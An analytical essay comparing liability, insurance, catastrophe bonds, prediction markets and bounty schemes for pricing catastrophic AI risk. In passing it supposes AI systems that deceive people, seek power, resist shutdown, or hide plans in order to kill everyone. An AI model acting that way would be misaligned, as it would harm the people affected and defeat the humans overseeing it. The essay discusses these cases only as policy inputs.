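Weil wants model evaluations to help estimate N. For each way in which a system might cause a catastrophe, one set of tests would estimate the probability that the system was capable of it, and another the probability that a capable system would do it. If there is a 1% chance that a system could kill everyone, and a 0.01% chance that it would do so if it could, the risk is one in a million. The sum of the risks across all the scenarios is a lower bound, since the testers will have missed some. Other evidence could include whether the system seeks power, deceives people or resists being shut down.

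Weil defines N by what a reasonable person would have estimated when the developer trained or deployed the system, given what the developer knew or should have known. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* therefore tells evaluators not to change their probabilities because an accident has happened. Elsewhere, Weil says that one advantage of liability is that a jury learns from the accident. The two positions are compatible if the accident serves only as evidence of what the developer should have known. Jurors may find that hard to apply. They would have to ignore the fact that a system that has just deceived a hundred patients looks more dangerous than it did before the trial, and also that it poses almost no danger after its withdrawal.

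### Obstacles in American law

A judge would decide, as questions of law, whether training a model is abnormally dangerous and whether the plaintiffs can ask for punitive damages. If they can, the jury would decide the amount, as a question of fact, after hearing experts from both sides argue over N and the elasticities. The judge could overturn the jury's figure if no reasonable jury could have reached it or if it exceeded the constitutional limits.

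Punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness, which few victims of an AI accident could prove. Weil objects, as Polinsky and Shavell do, that this requirement has little to do with deterrence, and he says state courts have the power to drop it. But Polinsky and Shavell's argument only partly supports his proposal, because it concerns harm that a company has done and escaped paying for, while Weil would also charge companies for harm that never happened.

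The Constitution's guarantee of due process also limits the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court rejected an award of $145 million on top of $1 million in compensatory damages and said few awards above a single-digit ratio would be acceptable. The ratio in Weil's clinical trial is 200 to 1. With N at $81 billion and the same $10 million of harm, it would be 8,100 to 1. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court also barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people outside the lawsuit, a group that includes nearly everyone Weil's damages are meant to protect. Weil says some precedents support high ratios, but he calls the barriers formidable.

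Weil would prefer legislation. Courts can't announce a policy before a case reaches them, and if AI develops quickly, companies may make the most dangerous decisions before the first case ends. Punitive damages influence those decisions only if companies expect them. A statute could settle the rules early and remove the malice requirement, but not the constitutional limits, which also apply to legislatures. It could also send part of the money to an AI safety fund, as his paper suggests, because otherwise each participant in the clinical trial would collect $20.1 million for a $100,000 injury.

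### Why not tax AI instead?

Weil prefers a Pigouvian tax for pollution, and he told Filan that he used to advocate one on carbon. Every ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, so a government can measure emissions and charge for them, but a flood victim can't trace the flood to one emitter. Weil thinks AI is the reverse. A victim can often tell which system did the harm, but two models of the same size may differ greatly in danger because one developer did more safety work. A tax on size would charge both developers the same. Researchers sometimes call the extra cost of building a safe system an "alignment tax". Weil wants liability to act as a "misalignment tax", and hopes it will be larger than the alignment tax.

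A government could try to tax each model according to its danger. Weil replies that officials who could measure danger well enough to do that could simply decide which models to allow. Yet a jury awarding his punitive damages has to estimate the same quantity, N. The jury has the advantage of estimating it later, only for systems that have failed, and with evidence from how they failed. But a tax would also reach developers whose systems never had a payable accident, and it would be easier to pay. If N is $81 billion, the tax is $81 billion however rare payable accidents are, while the award is $810 billion if the chance of a payable accident is one in ten.

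Some actions add to the danger too indirectly for anyone to win a lawsuit over them. Weil imagines that Meta publishes a model, Chinese companies learn from it and catch up, and OpenAI responds by rushing out a system that hurts people. Nobody could hold Meta liable for that, and Weil accepts that open-source releases may need direct regulation.

### Trout's four objections

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) raised four objections to Weil's punitive damages. Trout was then an independent researcher and now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. Weil doesn't seem to have answered him directly, but he has responded to similar points from other critics. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists a forthcoming paper by Weil on overcoming judgment-proofness.

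Trout first objects on legal grounds that nobody has used punitive damages this way before, that the awards might violate due process, and that the change in doctrine would affect all of tort law. Weil answers that state courts have the power to make the change and that it fits the purpose of punitive damages. A statute that applied only to AI would not affect the rest of tort law, but it would leave the due process problem unsolved.

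Trout also doubts that courts will find many payable harms that correlate with uninsurable ones. Weil agrees that his proposal fails if such accidents are unlikely, or if the cheapest ways to prevent them do little to reduce the risk of catastrophe, but he sees no strong reason to expect either. His clinical trial example of a correlated harm is plausible but hypothetical.

The third objection is that courts will improvise erratic estimates of the correlation without using all the available information. Weil points out that every policy on AI risk depends on some estimate of the danger, including a regulator's decision about how strict to be. He also told Filan that juries needn't be accurate as long as they aren't biased, because companies respond to the award they expect on average. But that holds only if the company can pay any award the jury might make. Suppose the right award is $8 billion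 and juries are equally likely to award nothing or $16 billion. The average award is correct, but a company that can pay only $10 billion expects to pay $5 billion, so the erratic awards deter it less than a certain award of $8 billion would.

Finally, Trout argues that a developer learns very little about what to fix from damages for a correlated accident, and that a good legal team may be a safer investment than safety research. Weil's formula is meant to reward whatever reduces N, but a developer can't foresee that reward unless it can predict how a jury will estimate N. Better evaluations would help, and Weil has asked safety researchers to develop them, but he doesn't say how to stop developers from spending the money on lawyers. With $2 billion at stake, a $100 million defense pays for itself if it reduces the expected award by just over 5%. Trout would avoid the trial by requiring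 developers to pay into a government insurance program before each training run, with fees based on the risk. He acknowledges that this can also be seen as a Pigouvian tax.

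## Compulsory insurance, state backstops and catastrophe bonds

Trout prefers a government program to Weil's punitive damages and would combine it with compulsory private insurance. Insurers would cover AI catastrophes that are very large but still payable, and the state would charge developers for the risk of anything worse. Hanson and Weil also want compulsory insurance, but mainly so that developers can pay what courts award. Trout's plan relies mostly on the premiums and fees, which every developer would pay whether or not its system ever hurt anyone.

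### Trout's nuclear model

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) models the private half of the plan on American nuclear power law. This half covers "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. A statute might define them by the size of the loss, the kind of technical failure, the threat involved (such as a biological weapon) or the target (such as a power grid). The developer would have strict, exclusive and limited liability for the harm such an event caused, but would not owe the additional damages Weil proposes for the harm it risked.

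Under strict liability, the developer could still argue that the victims wrongfully caused the accident or failed to limit their own losses. Trout favors strict liability because the developer can usually prevent a catastrophe more cheaply than anyone else, and because it poses far more danger to the public than the public poses to it.

Exclusive liability means that victims can claim only against the developer, even if another company adapted or deployed the model. Under Weil's proposal, victims could sue every company in the chain, and each company would need insurance against the same accident. Insurers limit how much money they put at risk in one industry, and they can offer more cover at a lower price if a single company carries the liability. Exclusivity also reduces lawsuits over who was to blame. But it gives companies deploying a model less reason to use it carefully. Trout relies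 on research finding that these companies can do less to prevent harm as models become more autonomous.

Limited liability means a cap on damages. Trout argues that premiums would be prohibitive without one, and that bankruptcy already limits what any company pays to what it owns. The law can improve on that by setting the cap well above what the company could pay on its own and requiring it to carry insurance. He doubts that raising the cap much above $200 billion, his example, would make developers more careful, because damages of that size hardly affect safety spending. He thinks a higher cap would only make them scale back their activity, and he wants premiums to stay affordable because AI may bring large benefits to outsiders.

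At $10 million a life, the $200 billion cap covers 20,000 deaths. A developer would owe the same for a million deaths as for 20,000, so the cap recreates by statute the judgment-proof problem that the insurance is supposed to solve. Trout offers no evidence that developers stop taking more care once their liability reaches $200 billion. It also isn't clearly bad if a higher cap makes developers do less, since strict liability is partly meant to have that effect. The figure doesn't meet Trout's own test for the richest developers either, since Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, is worth far more than $200 billion.

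### What the insurance rule would require

Trout adds a reason for compulsory cover that Shavell's model leaves out. The winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value, which economists call the winner's curse. Similarly, the company that builds the most powerful systems fastest is likely to be the one that most underestimates the danger. A premium makes that company act on an insurer's estimate of the danger instead of its own.

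By December 2025, Trout favored a more detailed rule that would require only the few developers at the frontier to insure against named catastrophes that policies usually exclude. They would need cover of $2 billion or more from a financially strong outside insurer. He warned against making many companies buy around $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm, because insurers would exclude catastrophes if the rule let them and the largest companies would use captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent. A captive would do little to correct a founder's optimism or the pressure to race.

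Nobody currently seems willing to sell that policy. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects that a few hundred million dollars of cover might cost 6–10% of the policy's limit, and that the market would probably fail much above $500 million. He therefore wants the government to push developers into forming a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. If they didn't, the government would make insurance companies share the risk through a joint underwriting association. Trout calls halting AI development for lack of insurance "a pyrrhic victory", but Weil would let a deployment be stopped if the developer could get neither an affordable policy nor capital from investors.

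Even if one of these insurers existed, $2 billion would cover only 1% of a $200 billion cap. Victims would depend on the developer's own assets for the rest, and a small developer would still be judgment-proof. Trout puts the upper limit of commercial insurance at about $20 billion, which would leave 90% of the cap uncovered.

### How the Price-Anderson Act works

Trout's model is the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957. Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021) write in *The Price-Anderson Act* that the law had two aims, to ensure there would be money for victims and to remove a barrier to private investment in nuclear power. Reactor owners must take on all liability for nuclear damage to the public, and after a severe release of radiation they must give up most of their legal defenses. These duties correspond to Trout's exclusive and strict liability.

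Money for victims comes in layers. The amounts below are from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, dated July 2025, and the main ones were unchanged in the August 2026 text of the federal regulations on eCFR.

| Layer | Who pays | Most it can provide per accident |
|---|---|---|
| Private cover | The insurers of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
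| Pooled premiums | The owners of all 95 reactors in the pool, up to about $158 million per reactor | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge of 5% | The same owners, up to about $7.9 million per reactor | $0.75 billion |
| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Whoever Congress chooses, if it acts | No fixed sum |

The private cover is ordinary insurance sold by a pool called American Nuclear Insurers. An average site pays about $1.5 million a year, or 0.3% of the limit. Trout estimates that AI cover would cost 20 to 33 times as much per dollar of protection.

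Owners pay nothing into the pooled layer until an accident somewhere uses up the private cover. Each then owes an equal share of the remaining damage for every reactor it owns, which is why these payments are called retrospective premiums. The regulations limit each reactor's payments to $24.7 million a year per accident, so collecting the full $158 million takes more than six years. Each owner must show every year that it could pay, for instance with a letter of credit or proof of enough cash flow. If an owner fails to pay, the Commission can pay in its place and take a claim on its property.

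The owners owe nothing above the cap. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains that further payments would need approval from Congress, and that the Act doesn't specify where the money would come from. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* therefore overstates the government's commitment when it describes the top layer as the government's.

No American accident has reached the pooled layer. The most expensive, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost private insurers about $71 million. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan involved three reactors and caused more than $90 billion in damage. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the liability cap for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion, because each reactor would trigger its own round of pooled premiums.

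The pooled layer would be hard to copy for AI. It spreads $15 billion over 95 reactors, whereas five frontier developers sharing the same sum would owe $3 billion each. They would owe it just after an AI disaster, when investors might be abandoning all of them. In theory, companies that may have to pay for a rival's accident should police each other. But Trout notes that although Congress added the pooled layer in 1975, nuclear operators did not set up an effective body to regulate themselves until after Three Mile Island, when they also began to pay some premiums in advance.

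### Is the cap a subsidy?

Free-market critics have attacked the Price-Anderson Act for decades. In *Determining the Price of Price-Anderson*, published in a magazine of the libertarian Cato Institute, Heyes (2002) argued that private investors generally pick good projects if they face the full consequences of their actions. A liability cap shields them from the worst consequences, so they may build plants that cost society more than they are worth. MasterResource, a free-market energy blog, notes that Congress has extended this "temporary" law five times, most recently for 40 years. It asks why private insurers can't take over if nuclear power is as safe as the industry maintains, and why safer plants should subsidize less safe ones.

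The Congressional Budget Office defined the subsidy as the difference between the premium for full cover and the premium for cover up to the cap. It judged the subsidy small when the cap was about $10 billion. Grist cites an Energy Information Administration estimate of roughly $30 million per reactor per year in 1991 dollars. Without adjusting for inflation, that is about 20 times what a whole site now pays for its private cover. Any such estimate depends on how likely very large accidents are, and nobody has enough experience to know that.

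Supporters reply that victims get a guaranteed source of money, sooner than through ordinary lawsuits and at little cost to taxpayers. At Three Mile Island, cover was available by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave, and insurance adjusters advanced evacuated families money for living expenses. Supporters can also cite Trout's point that unlimited liability doesn't help victims when a bankrupt company has nothing left.

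This reply is a better argument for compulsory insurance than for the cap. Congress could require $16.3 billion of cover and still leave the owner liable for damage beyond it. Victims of a larger accident would get the insurance money plus whatever else the company owned. The cap reserves that other property for shareholders, so its defenders need to show that nobody would invest otherwise. They had a good case in the 1950s, when utilities largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance, and the nuclear industry still considers the cap a condition for building new ones. AI developers, however, are already investing heavily without a cap.

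### The state as insurer of last resort

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a similar three-layer structure for AI, in which the government would commit in advance to absorbing the excess losses. In return, the government could demand security measures, transparency or contributions to the cost. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that such arrangements may leave the public with the losses while companies keep the profits. It finds that few scholars favor a scheme fully underwritten by the state, except where the government takes part in the risky activity or benefits from it directly.

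Trout responds to the worry about public losses by arguing that the public already carries this risk, because no government can credibly promise to refuse help to disaster victims or to let a vital industry collapse. Companies that expect a rescue take less care, and they now get this protection for free. His AI Disaster Insurance Program would charge them for it. Any developer training a model above a set level of effective compute (the amount of calculation, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms) would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. The state would take over liability too large for private insurance.

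Setting fees according to risk is the hard part. Trout criticizes the nuclear program for setting its fees for government protection by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by a fixed number. An operator could lower its fee only by designing a smaller plant, not by running it more safely.

For AI, a government agency would estimate how much harm various disasters would do, and a yearly survey would ask experts how likely those disasters are. The experts would include AI developers, because they know most about their own systems. Trout proposes paying respondents according to a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that are more common than respondents predicted. Suppose the survey asks whether the chance of a certain disaster exceeds 1%. If respondents predict on average that 20% of the others will answer yes, but 30% do, those who said yes earn a bonus. If respondents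 expect most of the others to be honest, each earns the most on average by being honest too.

Developers have a strong reason to lie, since a low estimate of the danger reduces their fees. Trout suggests very large bonuses, or ignoring a developer's answers when calculating its own fee. But under the second approach, a developer would gain by exaggerating the danger, because its answers would affect only its rivals' fees. Trout's requirement that the vast majority of respondents be independent experts is probably a better safeguard.

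Honest experts would still disagree enormously. Suppose nine experts put the chance that a training run leads to extinction at one in a billion, and a tenth expert puts it at one in 10,000. If eight billion lives are valued at $10 million each, the median estimate gives a fee of $80 million. The mean gives about $800 billion, which would amount to a ban. Trout doesn't specify which average to use. Hanson wanted a policy that people could support without agreeing on the risk, but Trout's requires them to settle on an estimate of it every year.

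A government fee nevertheless has advantages over Weil's jury awards. Like a tax, it doesn't depend on accidents whose damages developers can pay. Developers would know the fee before training began, and they would learn from the survey questions which dangers to reduce. They could also reveal what their private information implies about risk without handing over the information.

A court, however, can examine how the particular system failed. In the sample survey question, Trout describes the model only as "trained on compute x". If the fee is based on the answer, careful and careless developers pay the same for equally large training runs, which is Weil's objection to taxing models by size. Trout mentions individualized fees but doesn't explain how the survey would produce them.

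Governments have also misjudged catastrophic risk. A 1981 study inferred from nuclear premiums that insurers expected a serious reactor accident about once in 400 years of operation, while a government-commissioned study had estimated once in 20,000 years. Trout reports that when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission checked against actual accidents in 1992, the insurers' figure was more accurate. This is a single case, but it suggests that estimates are better when the people making them lose money for being wrong.

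Trout would spend part of the fees on safety research, which benefits all developers, so each would prefer the others to pay for it. The government would top up private contributions using a formula called quadratic financing. To set a project's total funding, the formula adds up the square roots of the private contributions and squares the sum. If four developers give $1 million each, the project receives $16 million, of which the government supplies $12 million. If one developer gives $4 million alone, the government adds nothing. Public money therefore goes to research that many developers find useful, though they could cheat by paying each other to contribute. Trout acknowledges that both this formula and the survey method need more testing.

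He concedes in a footnote to his paper that governments could not pay damages for human extinction either. The program could still deter a developer from risking extinction, because the developer pays the fee beforehand, but for that risk the program works as a tax rather than as insurance.

### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers already pass some of the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes on to investors through catastrophe bonds. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, January 2026) proposes letting AI developers do the same with extreme AI risk.

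1. The developer sets up a special purpose vehicle, a separate legal entity that holds the bond's money.
2. Investors buy the bonds, and the vehicle keeps their money in safe assets as collateral.
3. The developer pays the investors a yearly coupon, which works like an insurance premium.
4. If a defined AI catastrophe happens, the vehicle releases some or all of the collateral to pay for the damage, and the investors lose it.
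5. If the bond matures without a catastrophe, the investors get their money back.

A catastrophe bond's collateral is set aside from the start, so victims don't have to wait for payments from companies that the disaster may have ruined. This is an advantage over the Price-Anderson Act's pooled premiums.

The coupon has to cover investors' expected loss, plus a reward for taking a risk they can't estimate well. AI Frontiers assumes that investors will lose an average of 2% of the collateral a year, and sets the reward at four to six times that loss, a factor it calls the risk multiple. The coupon is therefore between 2% + (4 × 2%) = 10% and 2% + (6 × 2%) = 14%. If five large developers each pay $10 million a year, their combined $50 million would cover the coupon on roughly $350 million of collateral at 14%, or $500 million at 10%.

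That is very little beside the harms in question, as the table shows.

| Sum | Amount | Multiple of $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Insured losses from the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 | $3 billion | 6 |
| Size that AI Frontiers thinks the bond market could reach within years | $3–5 billion | 6–10 |
| Price-Anderson cap for an accident at one reactor | $16.3 billion | 33 |
| Damage from Fukushima | Over $90 billion | 180 |
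| Trout's example of a cap for AI | $200 billion | 400 |
| A million deaths at $10 million each | $10 trillion | 20,000 |

At $10 million a life, the initial collateral would cover 35 to 50 deaths. AI Frontiers describes that amount as a floor, but bonds of this size would mostly cover accidents that a large developer could pay for without them. Backing Trout's $200 billion with bonds at the same rates would cost developers $20–28 billion a year.

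Catastrophe bonds are also expensive. Assuming a 2% expected loss, developers pay $50 million a year for cover that investors expect to pay out $7–10 million a year. Few developers would choose to pay five to seven times the expected payout, especially while their liability remains unclear. AI Frontiers suggests that regulators could require a minimum amount of cover as a condition of a license.

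Because investors bear the loss, the bonds give a developer a reason to be safer only if the coupon it pays depends on how careful it is. AI Frontiers proposes a Catastrophic Risk Index, similar to a credit rating, that would add a surcharge for developers with poor safety practices. But on $100 million of collateral, a 10% coupon costs $10 million a year and a 14% coupon costs $14 million. Even if the surcharge covered that whole range, better practices would save a developer only $4 million a year. Frontier developers already spend hundreds of millions a year on safety research and compliance, according to AI Frontiers.

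The contract also has to define the catastrophe that triggers payment, and each type of trigger has a weakness. If the bond pays when a court awards damages, the money will go to the right victims but may take years to reach them. If it pays on a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources, victims get the money quickly, but the bond may pay when there is no disaster or fail to pay when there is one. A bond could also pay when AI-related losses across the whole industry pass a certain total. That avoids arguments over which company was responsible, but it weakens each company's reason to take care, because they all share the cost. AI Frontiers suggests that the most practical design may combine triggers, so that a measurable event moves the money into escrow and a court ruling releases it.

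Investors like hurricane bonds partly because hurricanes have little to do with the stock market. An AI disaster would probably lower AI share prices, so investors who own those shares would lose on both the shares and the bond. AI Frontiers suggests that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology stocks while they collect the coupon. Those bets lose money if the stocks keep rising, so investors would want a higher coupon to compensate. The same $50 million in payments would then support less than the estimated $350–500 million.

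AI Frontiers argues that if investors refused to buy the bonds at plausible prices, the danger might be greater than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors could also stay away because the trigger was vague or because they already owned too many AI shares. The bonds' price would also be almost useless for estimating the risk of extinction, since investors would be no worse off in an extinction for having held the bonds.

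## Prediction markets and privately enforced fines

Hanson has proposed two approaches that don't require a victim who can sue. The first is prediction markets, set up mainly to produce prices that governments can use to choose policies, whereas a catastrophe bond puts a price on risk only as a by-product of paying for damage. The second is a system of fines that private investigators would enforce for profit, and others have adapted it to AI.

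### Betting on a license or a pause

Hanson described decision markets in a 1999 article and later gave the name "futarchy" to a form of government based on them. Voters and their representatives would decide what they want and how to measure it. Traders would bet on how each proposed policy would affect that measure, and the government would adopt the policy with the best forecast.

Suppose Congress is choosing among a licensing law for frontier developers, a six-month pause and doing neither. It opens a market for each option, in which a contract pays $1 if AI systems cause a disaster that kills at least a million people by the end of 2032. Only bets in the market for the option Congress chooses stand, and the rest are refunded. A similar set of markets forecasts American economic output over the same years.

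| Congress chooses | Price of the disaster contract | Forecast output, 2027–2032 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 cents | $215.0 trillion |
| License | 3 cents | $214.9 trillion |
| Pause | 4 cents | $214.8 trillion |

If these estimates are taken at face value, the license lowers the chance of a disaster by two percentage points and costs $100 billion of output. At $10 million a life, those two points are worth $200 billion, so Congress should pass the law. The pause costs $200 billion and prevents only $100 billion of expected loss, so Congress should reject it. Legislators could reach these conclusions without understanding AI. They would only have to decide how much output to give up to save a life.

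But prices this low are hard to trust. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, an article in the betting site Manifold's newsletter, points out that traders won't tie up money in a market if a savings account pays better. In the example, someone sure there will be no disaster can bet against it at 95 cents and collect $1 six years later, a gain of 5%. A savings account at 4% interest would gain about 27% in that time. Nobody therefore has much reason to correct a price that is a few cents too high, and this matters because the case for the license depends on two cents. The exchange could fix much of this by paying interest on traders' deposits.

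Manipulation is another worry. Hanson denies that it is a serious problem, but the Manifold newsletter disagrees and cites a study on its own site. Manipulators should lose money to other traders in the long run, but a developer that expected a licensing law to cost it $1 billion might still accept a $50 million loss to make the law look bad.

### The causation objection

In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (June 2025), the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argued that decision markets estimate the wrong quantity. A conditional price estimates the chance of a disaster given that Congress passes the law, but Congress needs to know how passing the law would affect that chance. The price fails to isolate that effect whenever the choice of policy reveals something else about the world. For example, if President Trump declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine, traders would raise their estimate of the risk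 of nuclear war partly because the declaration suggested he was in a mood to take other risks too.

The same thing could make a good AI law look bad. Suppose a licensing law would halve the risk of disaster in any circumstances, but Congress is much more likely to pass it after seeing alarming evidence in a secret briefing.

| What the briefing contains | Chance of this | Chance Congress passes the law | Risk with the law | Risk without it |
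|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing alarming | 80% | 10% | 1% | 2% |
| Alarming evidence | 20% | 90% | 10% | 20% |

Traders who haven't seen the briefing should pay about 7 cents for the disaster contract if the law passes and 2.5 cents if it doesn't. These prices make the law appear to nearly triple the risk, when it actually cuts the risk in half. The traders have made no mistake, because if the law passes, the briefing was probably alarming.

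Dynomight used a thought experiment about two coins to question whether letting the market make the decision would avoid this problem, even though Congress's private reasons would then no longer matter. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. People trade contracts on both coins, and the organizers flip the coin with the higher price. A contract on that coin pays $1 if it lands heads, and the organizers cancel the bets on the other coin.

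A is the better coin, but B will have the higher price if traders expect to learn before the market closes whether B always lands heads or always lands tails. If it always lands heads, its price rises and the contract pays $1. If it always lands tails, its price collapses, the organizers flip A instead, and B's buyers get their money back. So buyers of B can't lose as long as they pay less than $1. When Manifold user Bolton Bailey ran this as a real market, traders pushed B up to about 90%.

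For AI policy, this would favor whichever option people understand least. If a pause might turn out to be either excellent or useless, and evidence is likely to arrive before the decision, traders will overpay for the pause because they get refunds if it looks useless and is rejected.

Dynomight also proved that no change to the payouts solves the problem. Nobody observes what would have happened under the canceled option, so payouts can't depend on it. Two traders who disagree only about that outcome will bid the same amount, so the price can't show which of them is right. Dynomight still wants more conditional markets, but would be as suspicious of their prices as of a study showing that people with more vitamin D live longer.

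In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (August 2025), Hanson replied that he had known about this bias since 1999. He agreed that the coin prices would be badly wrong, but blamed a particular sequence in which traders set a price, new information arrives, and then someone makes the decision. He suggested several ways to avoid this sequence.

- Let people who know what the decision makers know trade in the market.
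- Announce the time of the decision just before making it, and use the prices at that moment.
- If the time is uncertain, hold a new market before each possible decision, with "wait" as one of the options.
- Make some decisions at random, so that the choice reveals nothing.

In the licensing example, the remedy works if insiders can trade after seeing the briefing. The final prices with and without the law will then be 1 cent and 2 cents if the briefing was reassuring, or 10 cents and 20 cents if it was alarming. Either way, the prices correctly show that the law halves the risk. But Congress would have to let people bet using classified briefings, and probably let AI companies' employees bet using secrets about their own models. Randomizing the decision would avoid that, but no legislature is likely to choose a national pause by lottery, and a single pause would be a very small experiment.

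Hanson's answer is therefore good for scheduled decisions whose evidence traders can see, but weaker for AI policy, where much of the important evidence is secret and an emergency could force a decision at any time. The Manifold newsletter took a similar middle position, comparing the flaw to gerrymandering, which republics have to guard against but which doesn't discredit them. It also reported that Manifold's traders beat an opponent 4–3 at rock paper scissors by using decision markets to choose their moves, though it didn't claim that this more favorable test proved much.

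Governments have barely used any of these ideas in policy, and as of October 2026 none seems to have used a market on AI risk to choose a policy. A July 2026 Marginal Revolution blog post, *From prediction markets to decision markets and beyond*, estimated from market prices that one candidate was reducing the Democrats' chance of winning an election by about 10 percentage points. The estimate depended on the same kind of causal assumption, in this case that news about whether he would drop out had no other effect on the race. Politicians are also turning against betting markets in general. *Robin Hanson on Prediction Markets, Gambling, and the Future of Forecasting* (Jaffee, Puccini and Hanson, 2026) discusses a new Minnesota law that makes prediction markets a crime.

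### Tickets to a disaster refuge

Ordinary bets on extinction fail because the winners could never collect. The price would stay near zero however great the danger was.

In *Refuge Markets*, a 2008 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson proposed selling tickets to a refuge, such as a mine stocked with years of food and power. He wanted something people could buy in advance that would keep its value until as close to a disaster as possible. Forty hunter-gatherers or subsistence farmers would live in the refuge with ten technical experts and thirty amateurs, and it would open every six months for supplies and new residents. Each ticket would give its holder one of the amateur places for a set period. If a disaster started to look more likely, tickets would become more valuable, and early buyers could sell them at a profit before it happened.

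Ticket prices would also change with interest rates, incomes and the local economy. Hanson's *Compare Refuge, Resort* proposed correcting for this by pairing each refuge with a nearby resort that is equally spartan but gives little protection. The number of resort tickets people will trade for one refuge ticket then indicates the danger. He thought a refuge could be fairly cheap, since a $2 million shelter could keep 36 people alive for four years.

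Suppose a month at the resort costs $1,000. A buyer values her life at $10 million and sees a 1-in-10,000 chance of a disaster that month that would kill her anywhere but in the refuge. She should pay an extra $1,000 for the refuge, or $2,000 in total. If refuge tickets valid only if Congress passes a licensing law sell for $1,500, while the matching resort tickets still cost $1,000, the extra payment has halved. This suggests that buyers expect the law to halve the risk. Hanson's own example was a geoengineering program. Markets in these tickets would still be decision markets, so the causation objection applies to them too.

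A reader objected that governments would confiscate the tickets in a crisis. In the later post, Hanson considered the related risk that a refuge's administrators might turn away people with valid tickets. He argued that prices would still be useful if buyers had a substantial chance of getting in, and would distort the comparison between policies only if that chance depended heavily on the policy chosen. *Futarchy, xrisks and near misses* raises another problem, that people who bet on a disaster make money only if it happens. Reselling the ticket early avoids this, but only if there are warning signs and other traders take them seriously.

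A worse problem with the tickets is that a refuge might not protect anyone from foom. A system determined to kill everyone could presumably find a mine with 80 people in it, and if it hid its plans until the last moment, ticket holders would not have time to get there. Tickets to a refuge that wouldn't save anyone are worth no more than resort tickets, so their price would be the same as if there were no danger. Refuge markets could help to estimate the risk of a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, including one that AI made more likely, but they would be almost useless for estimating the risk of the kind of AI disaster that Hanson's foom liability is meant to prevent.

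### Fine-insured bounties

Hanson designed fine-insured bounties for ordinary crime. He wanted private investigators to compete for rewards, so that police officers could no longer protect each other by staying silent. The scheme in his post *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime* works roughly as follows.

1. The legal system sets a fine and a bounty for each crime.
2. Everyone has to buy insurance that would cover at least a few million dollars in fines. Going without it is the only crime that needs some other official punishment.
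3. Each insurer and client agree on a premium and on any monitoring. They can also agree on what will happen to the client after a conviction, including prison.
4. A bounty hunter pays to collect evidence of a crime and to prosecute it.
5. If the court convicts, the insurer pays the fine and the hunter collects the bounty.

In *Bounty Hunter Blackmail*, Hanson sets the fine by dividing the harm by the chance of being caught, much as Polinsky and Shavell do for damages, and then adding the cost of enforcement. If a crime does $100,000 of harm, half the offenders get caught, and enforcement costs $20,000, the fine is $220,000. The bounty should be much smaller than the fine because competing hunters will spend almost as much on investigations as they expect to earn. If the bounty were close to the fine, most of the crime's cost to society would come from investigating it.

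The website Extinction Bounties applies the scheme to AI. Its statement of aims, *The Goal*, defines the offence roughly as training a model more powerful than existing ones. Using existing models or building products on them would remain legal. The people who do the forbidden work would owe the fines personally, and whoever exposed them first would collect the bounty.

Under Hanson's formula, the fine for a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would be $82 billion even if every offender were caught, according to Extinction Bounties' *How large should an extinction bounty be?*, which uses much the same arithmetic as Weil. Since nobody could pay that, the site suggests fining each person something like $1 million and letting hunters claim it again, perhaps every day, if the work continues. A project with 500 researchers would then owe $500 million a day. According to the site, much smaller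 sums would probably be enough, because people who can build frontier models have plenty of other well-paid jobs to choose from.

Insurers would pay the fines of the people they cover, so they would have reason to monitor them. Extinction Bounties' *The Forward* compares them to aviation insurers, which refused to cover airlines that didn't meet strict maintenance and training standards. The comparison is imperfect because flying is legal. An insurer has no reason to cover a client who plans to break the law every day, so it would mostly cover and monitor people whose legal work is close to what is banned, such as engineers who adapt existing models. The site also leaves open whether insurance should be compulsory, and *What if someone cannot pay an extinction bounty they are guilty for?* proposes jail for people who run out of money. Extinction Bounties' version therefore depends much less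 on insurance than Hanson's.

Privately enforced fines could help enforce either a ban or foom liability, though the two approaches are very different. A legislature could use them against developers who train without a license or without liability insurance. It could also pay bounty hunters for proving that a company had hidden its system's role in an accident, which would help to enforce foom liability. In each case the fine could fall due before a catastrophe, while the offender still had money and courts still existed to collect it.

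### False accusations, secrecy and foreign developers

Hunters get paid only if they win, and Hanson would also make them pay for any harm they cause while pursuing suspects. Extinction Bounties' *The Catches* argues that this discourages baseless claims, but it might not discourage weak ones. With a $10 million bounty, a case with a 2% chance of success is worth bringing if it costs less than $200,000, and competitors could use such cases to harass each other.

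A vague definition of the offence would make this worse. *The Goal* recommends leaving the definition a little fuzzy, while *The Catches* warns that poorly defined offences could scare researchers away from useful work, including AI safety. The warning is more persuasive, because if nobody can tell whether an experiment is legal, hunters will test the question in court, and insurers will charge for the uncertainty or forbid the experiment. A limit on the computing power used in training would be cruder, but violations would be much easier to prove.

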